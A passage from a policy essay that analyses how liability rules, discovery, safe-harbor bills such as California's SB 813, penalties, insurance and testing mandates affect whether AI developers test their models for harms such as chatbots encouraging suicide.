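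About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the deal ended the trial and settled the claims of 47 states. Private lawsuits continued. Meta had appealed the *K.G.M.* verdict in July, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported. In October it settled with another teenager during a trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

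Meta's settlement with the states does not show that the company should never have studied its teenage users, though an executive at another company might draw that conclusion. Because the case was settled, nobody can say how much of the $17 billion was due to the research. The states also accused Meta of hiding what it had found, and a company that published its findings and acted on them would be much less exposed to that accusation.

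A company without researchers could still have its own employees testify against it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified on the first day about his 14-year-old daughter's experiences on Instagram, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026).

Stopping a study can also create evidence against a company. In a court filing made public in November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that Meta had found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. They said Meta then ended the project instead of publishing the result. Meta replied that it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. A jury that believed the plaintiffs could judge the decision to stop more harshly than the finding. A company that wants to benefit from not knowing has to avoid studying the question at all, which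 is hard once its employees suspect the answer.

### Whether liability discourages AI developers from investigating

Ramakrishnan favors negligence but worries that liability discourages AI developers from investigating risks. Companies have commercial reasons not to look for problems with their products, and lawsuits give them another. A thorough investigation can give plaintiffs evidence that the product caused the harm. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which could expose the company to punitive damages.

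Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, whose makers also have to satisfy regulators who can demand tests, reports or recalls. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure but leaves the choice of tests to developers. Society also depends unusually heavily on AI developers to find the risks of their own products.

Strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because evidence that a company knew of a danger would still increase the damages a jury awards. Ramakrishnan also points out that a developer can make it harder to prove that its model caused any harm. Suppose criminals could use a model for cyberattacks. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its usage logs might show that an attacker used it. If it lets anyone download the model, there may be no such record, so the more dangerous choice may carry less legal risk. Under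 negligence, the developer at least has to consider that a jury might find the decision to publish careless. Strict liability would remove that risk while still letting the developer benefit from the missing evidence.

The main counterargument is that a company with a good testing record is more likely to win in court. Evidence of its efforts to reduce errors helped OpenAI win *Walters*, and the company is relying on its testing of GPT-4o to defend itself against the Raines' lawsuit. A developer that had never tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal users would have to explain why to a jury.

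Lawsuits can also bring information to light. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022) that negligence does this better than strict liability, because under negligence plaintiffs have to investigate what the company did wrong. Ramakrishnan cites a study of car recalls which found that private lawyers' investigations had directly helped start some of them. But if companies respond to such investigations by studying less, lawyers will have fewer reports to find, and later lawsuits will reveal less.

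How these effects balance probably depends on the harm. If a single transcript is likely to bring a developer before a jury, the developer needs a record of careful testing, and not knowing about the harm offers little protection. If the harm shows up only when many users are compared, the developer may never face a lawsuit unless it makes that comparison itself. Liability therefore seems more likely to prompt tests of whether chatbots encourage suicide than studies of whether they make people lonelier. No one appears to have directly measured either effect among AI developers.

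### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Liability has a different problem with catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. In a footnote, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, which might differ in how thoroughly they test the model. The first three columns below use the footnote's figures, and the others follow from them if the company loses everything it owns whenever the catastrophe happens:

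| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Company's expected loss of assets | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

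The comprehensive regime is best for the public. Moving to it from the advanced regime costs an extra $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But under strict liability the company would choose the basic regime, because it has the lowest total cost to the company.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a reason to test more, because a jury might excuse it if it took enough care. The figures support this for the advanced regime but not for the comprehensive one. If a jury would certainly hold the company liable under the basic regime, the advanced regime would be cheaper for the company as long as a jury would excuse it more than 60 percent of the time. The comprehensive regime would cost $200 million even if a jury were certain to excuse the company, more than three times the total cost of the basic regime.

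A company with more assets would test more thoroughly. Under strict liability, the comprehensive regime becomes the cheapest choice once the company's assets exceed $37.5 billion. Under a negligence rule, that threshold falls to $30 billion if a jury would reliably excuse a company that used the comprehensive regime but not one that did less. The negligence rule therefore strengthens the incentive to test, but less than having enough assets to pay damages does.

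Ramakrishnan adds two points that the arithmetic leaves out. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue internally that better testing might save the company in court, an argument they lose under strict liability. After a disaster, though, either rule could lead a company that expects to lose everything at judgment to gamble on a risky new model that may earn enough to keep it in business.

### Discovery and privilege

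For smaller harms, the company's main concern may be who gets to read its evaluations. Once a lawsuit passes the early stages, the plaintiff can use discovery to demand any relevant document that isn't privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case. That includes test results, drafts, chat messages and objections from employees who wanted to delay a launch. A judge can keep trade secrets from the public, but the plaintiff's lawyers will usually see them.

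Some companies try to protect sensitive investigations by having their lawyers commission them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. An engineer could refuse to reveal what they told the company's lawyer about a failed test, but couldn't refuse to reveal that the test failed. A related protection for work product covers material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but generally not material that it would have created anyway.

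After a data breach in 2019, Capital One's lawyers hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, but a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and the court found that the bank would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer would have even more trouble claiming that it ran a routine evaluation before release to prepare for a trial.

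A developer that claims privilege over an evaluation also gives up the evaluation's value as a defense. It can't normally tell a jury that it tested thoroughly while refusing to let the plaintiff see the tests.

Companies have sometimes asked courts to recognize a separate privilege for honest self-criticism, with little success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply one to routine pre-accident safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have many other reasons to review safety and would rarely stop because a plaintiff might read the results. Wagner's evidence on chemicals gives some reason to doubt that companies would keep testing. But a shipping line has more obvious reasons to inspect its ships than a chemical company has to look for a cancer that may appear in 20 years.

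### The rule on later repairs

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which kept Taser's later warning out of evidence in *Rosa*, gives companies some protection when they fix a problem. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might delay a fix for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

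The rule protects evaluations much less, because a test doesn't make anyone safer until the company acts on it. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule doesn't cover tests and reports made after an accident. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the Tenth Circuit allowed evidence of a stress test that the manufacturer had run after a crash.

Suppose a user dies in May, and the developer investigates, finds that the chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations, and retrains the chatbot in June. The user's family probably can't use the retraining to prove that the developer was negligent, but they may well be able to use the investigation that led to it. Rule 407 therefore encourages developers to fix problems they already understand but gives them little reason to investigate further.

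The rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. If an old version of the chatbot were still available in July and injured a second user, that user could use the June retraining as evidence that the developer knew about the problem. Developers change their models so often that many fixes will come after one person's injury and before another's.

### Whether developers publish less

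Publishing a bad test result may add less legal risk than it appears to, because a plaintiff can probably obtain the result in discovery anyway. But publication can help people decide to sue and write a detailed complaint before discovery begins. The Raines, for example, took their most specific evidence from a system card that OpenAI had published. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general who sued in October 2026 cited OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

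A cautious company could respond by publishing less detail. It might report in a system card that a model "improved" on self-harm tests without giving the scores. This would be a loss to deployers and to researchers trying to reproduce the result.

Competitors can use a published test for free, as Wagner observed of chemical research, but the paper may also put both them and the company that published it on notice of the failure. If that company later skips its own test to meet a launch date, a jury will probably be unsympathetic.

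Secrecy also carries legal risks. A company that has openly reported a weakness can more easily deny that it concealed the danger, and it has some evidence that it warned people. Meta's trial shows how damaging an accusation of concealment can be. Publication may well be the safer choice for a developer that plans to fix what it finds, and is riskiest for one that expects to find a serious problem and sell the model anyway.

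### Outside evaluators

A developer can also have outsiders test its model. A jury will probably trust a favorable report from an independent group more than one from the company's own staff. An unfavorable report gives the developer actual knowledge of the problem, and a confidentiality agreement wouldn't necessarily stop a plaintiff from subpoenaing the report. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore limit what evaluators can test or ask them to report problems by telephone instead of in writing.

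Evaluators have little power to resist such limits because they rely on developers for access. Ramakrishnan adds that former employees of the leading developers founded many evaluation groups and make up much of their staff, and that some may still own shares in the companies they evaluate. METR, one of the best-known groups, employs people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A plaintiff's lawyer could use these connections to argue that a favorable report deserves less weight, even if the evaluators did their work honestly.

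A dispute at OpenAI shows how sensitive the relationship can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

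Both sides have a plausible case. A developer has to protect its trade secrets and users' data, and it can't let each employee decide what to share with outsiders. But an evaluator needs candid information about a model to know what to test, and employees who work with it every day are often the best source. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the policies said.

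There is no public evidence that OpenAI fired the three researchers because of the lawsuits it faces. But in a letter, they said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, employees may put fewer objections in writing, which could limit what future plaintiffs learn, and may tell evaluators less about where a model is likely to fail.

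## Proposals to make liability reward testing

In the chatbot example, testing cost the developer an average of $8 million, while not testing cost $5 million if plaintiffs could prove their case only a quarter of the time. A new law would change the developer's decision only if it closed that $3 million gap by rewarding testing or making it more expensive to skip, and some current proposals would do neither.

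### Protection for developers that pass outside verification

A safe harbor is a statutory protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed would gain a safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of verifying compliance.

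The protection covers only misuse, so a patient could still sue over a tool that misread a scan, but the victims of a hacker who used a certified model could not sue its developer. A suicide would be harder to classify. If a teenager got past a chatbot's refusals by saying a question was for a story, the developer would probably call that misuse.

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 in California originally went much further. In the March 2025 version, a certificate from a private body would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A later version replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The enacted version only lets a court consider an audit as evidence.

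The chatbot example can show how much these differences matter. Suppose the developer also expects to lose $10 million in other lawsuits, $6 million of it over misuse, and a certificate costs $1 million. Suppose too that a presumption of care would halve what plaintiffs win, and that an audit used only as evidence would reduce it by a tenth. With these invented figures, the developer's average costs in millions of dollars would be:

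| Effect of the certificate | No test, no certificate | Certificate that requires the test | Certificate that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defense (SB 813 in March 2025) | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Protection for misuse only (Ball) | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Presumption of care (later SB 813) | 15 | 14 | 8.5 |
| Evidence only (SB 813 as enacted) | 15 | 18 | 14.5 |

Each of the three stronger protections gives the developer a reason to run the test if the verifier requires it. But in every row, the cheapest choice is a certificate that doesn't require the test. The verifier's requirements therefore matter more than the size of the reward, and verifiers that compete for paying customers have a reason to require less. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they would have to withstand strong commercial pressure.

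A checklist can also become outdated. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball considers a simpler compromise in which following industry best practices would protect a company from liability. In April 2025, those practices probably did not include a test for sycophancy in long conversations. A developer could have followed them all, missed the sycophancy and still been protected, because a court could no longer rule, as Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had done too little.

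### What became of SB 813

Fathom, the AI policy group that sponsored the bill, had an interest in the outcome. It told the legislature that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the private governance paper appeared, but wrote that the views in it were personal.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California among the bill's opponents. The attorneys, who represent injured people, would have lost cases. The Chamber's members might have gained a defense, but they may have feared that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice once customers and insurers asked for it.

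The committee's staff objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people bear losses they did not cause. They also found the checks on certifiers weak, because the bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry, let each applicant audit its own independence, and did not allow the attorney general to modify an applicant's plan.

The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would try again with a different kind of legal protection. By July 2026, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

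Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

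That sentence adds little to existing law, since OpenAI could already offer evidence of its testing in *Walters*. It may still stop a judge from excluding an audit, and a plaintiff could presumably use an unfavorable one. The law is unlikely to make a developer test if it had decided not to, but it avoids the worst result in the table, in which a company gains immunity with a weak certificate.

The final law lets a verifier accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops a company from paying for a favorable result, but a verifier that fails too many customers may still lose business. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article on the state's website, describes a related problem with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which used about $400,000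 in free OpenAI credits and a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This shows how hard it is to investigate a developer without its help, though it doesn't prove that METR's findings were biased.

Other states are similarly cautious. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a voluntary pilot program. The proposed federal RISE Act would offer much stronger protection, but only for tools that professionals use.

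### Penalties for not investigating

A legislature could instead penalize developers that fail to investigate a risk, disclose what they know, or hire independent evaluators. These penalties would have very different effects on developers' decisions to test.

A penalty for failing to investigate addresses the problem directly. In the chatbot example, a fine of just over $3 million would be enough to make the developer test, if the regulator always noticed a missing test. The $1 million cap on penalties under SB 53 would be too low, even if that law required the test. If the penalty applied only after a plaintiff won in court, it would have to exceed $60 million. The chatbot has a 20 percent chance of having the flaw, and plaintiffs then have a 25 percent chance of winning, so the developer would pay the penalty only 5 percent of the time.

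Penalizing developers for failing to disclose test results could discourage testing further, because a developer that tested would risk a penalty for describing its results badly, while one that never tested would have no results to disclose. The law could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose which serious risks they had *not* tested for. A developer might then run a test to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a gap.

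A penalty for failing to hire evaluators would be the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a contract exists. The penalty would have changed the developer's decision only if the evaluators could choose the test. A company that hired them to test its system's hacking ability could comply without learning how the system responds to suicidal users.

The main objection to all three proposals is that they could encourage box-ticking. If any investigation satisfies the law, a developer can spend $100,000 on a test that almost never finds the flaw. To prevent this, a regulator or jury would have to judge the quality of the test, which is already difficult in negligence cases. Plaintiffs' lawyers would gain from penalties paid as extra damages, but not from fines paid to the state.

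Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could adequately solve the problem. On that view, courts can improve negligence law, but society also needs a regulator or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt.

### The AI LEAD Act

Other bills would make developers easier to sue without changing the test itself. US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act at the end of September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle one of the main disputes in *Garcia* and the cases against OpenAI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all sue developers, including for defective design and failure to warn.

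The bill would encourage testing if it made plaintiffs succeed more often. In the chatbot example, their success rate would have to rise from 25 percent to more than 40 percent. Easier access to court might raise it that much where a transcript shows what went wrong. But plaintiffs who claimed a lack of reasonable care would often still have to prove what a test that was never run would have found. The bill would help much less with harms that appear only when someone compares thousands of users.

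Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praises the bill for placing responsibility on AI companies. The bill would advance the Center's campaign against harmful technology design. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. A small developer, for instance, could face suits from several governments as well as from users, and the cost of defending against them might ruin it even if it had tested well.

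The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. Like the RISE Act, it will expire in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

### The senators' bill on hacking by AI agents

On September 30, 2026, Hawley led a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents and argued that developers should pay for them. The next day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability under the bill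 if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.

"Should have known" is the right wording for encouraging tests, but the criminal penalties may discourage them. Murphy said that executives could go to jail, and an executive who fears prison may not want a test result proving that the company knew of a danger. If the company never tested, prosecutors would find it much harder to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it should have known. Congress could reduce this problem by reserving criminal penalties for companies that found a danger and ignored it, while keeping civil liability for those that failed to look for one.

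Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators argued liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He also warned that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI because they often require proof of intent.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of the Republican party and the White House. Other Republicans on the panel mostly stressed competition with China, and Democrats focused on mandatory standards. OpenAI, an obvious potential defendant, said it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar," but did not endorse the bill. The bill does not appear to have advanced since.

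A week after the hearing, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill also appears to have gone no further.

### Bills that would override state law

A federal bill that overrode state tort law could undo many of these incentives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and one safety group thought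 it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators discussed a different bargain in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

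The secretary's power to demand proof could lead a developer to test before anyone sues. A developer with no test results would have little to show the secretary, and a delayed launch could easily cost it more than the $3 million it saved by not testing. But the negotiators were mainly concerned with catastrophes, so the secretary might never ask how a chatbot responds to suicidal users.

Developers would benefit from one set of national rules instead of fifty. Injured people would be affected most by whether "state AI laws" includes the ordinary negligence and product liability rules they rely on. A federal statute could override SB 53 without affecting the Raines' lawsuit. If it also barred lawsuits like theirs, the developer in the chatbot example would owe nothing for an untested flaw, and the gap would grow from $3 million to $8 million.

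Neither draft appears to have become law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate bill the most likely means of action in 2026 but expected it to be difficult to pass.

### Insurance

An insurer can reward testing by charging less to companies that do it, or by refusing to cover those that don't. It may also have seen similar claims against many companies and so know more about which tests prevent harm.

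But testing saves an insurer money only on claims it would otherwise have to pay. In the chatbot example, testing would save the insurer an average of $5 million, so it could not profitably offer a discount larger than that, and the developer would still have to spend $8 million on testing to get the discount. Insurance passes on the incentives that liability creates, even where they are weak, so it can't fully correct for injuries that nobody can prove.

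Cyber insurance gives another reason for doubt. The insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security. Insurers have struggled to learn which precautions work, and have often relied on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods also found that lawyers discourage written reports after data breaches because plaintiffs might obtain them. Insurers would likewise struggle to learn which AI precautions work if developers avoided putting bad test results in writing.

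Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers have good reason to worry, because a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. A hospital without coverage has more reason to test its AI tools, since it would have to pay for any injuries itself. But if a small clinic without coverage can't pay, its injured patients may get no compensation.

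Compulsory insurance would be most useful where a developer's assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *It's Time for Accountability*, 2026), and its technology will probably stay in use under license. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them. If the law had required the company to carry enough insurance, the insurer would have risked its own money and so had a reason to ask about testing before launch.

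Hyperdimensional suggests covering catastrophes through a collective scheme like the federally supported one for nuclear power. Ball thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. But if every developer paid the same into the pool, careful companies would subsidize careless ones, so the pool would need to inspect its members' testing and charge them accordingly. The nuclear scheme also limits what the industry has to pay, so the victims of a large enough disaster would depend on Congress for further compensation.

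### Testing required by law

A law that required tests before release, as the law generally does for drugs and pesticides, would make most of this arithmetic unnecessary.

Anthropic now supports mandatory third-party testing for itself and its largest competitors. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced models to airplanes and proposed that the government block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a qualified third party would have to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Evaluators could have no financial interest in the developer. They would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

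Anthropic can afford such tests and already runs many, so the rule might cost it less than it would cost a rival. That is a reason to examine the details, but not to reject them. The larger limitation is that the four risks do not include a chatbot encouraging suicide.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. It wants Congress to require such tests, with public results, and to give companies a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to minors.

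Many Republicans resist new mandates because they fear falling behind China. On September 29, 2026, AI executives instead signed a White House commitment to certain safety values. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding," and it includes controls and audits, but a company that breaks it may face no penalty unless a court treats the commitment as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

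The value of a testing mandate depends on the test it requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know. If Congress had required a self-harm test by law in 2024, it might have chosen the single questions that GPT-4o passed perfectly. A better law would specify which failure to test for and let an agency update the method every few months.

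Small developers have a stronger objection, which is that a test could cost more than the harm it would prevent. A $2 million test is cheap if a flaw in a chatbot could cause $100 million in harm. But if a startup's chatbot has one-hundredth as many users, the same flaw might cause $1 million in harm. With a 20 percent chance of the flaw, the expected harm would be $200,000, a tenth of the cost of the test. For this kind of harm, a threshold based on the number of users would make more sense than one based on computing power. Government could also pay for shared tests. A bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for advanced AI, although for different risks.

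Lawmakers should also keep liability in place when they require testing. A developer whose required test finds the flaw must choose between a $30 million fix and the risk of paying $100 million in damages. The fix is cheaper if plaintiffs would succeed more than 30 percent of the time. They succeeded only 25 percent of the time when nobody had tested, but a bad test result on file would make their case much easier to prove. If the law gave the developer immunity for running the test, the developer would have little financial reason to fix the flaw.
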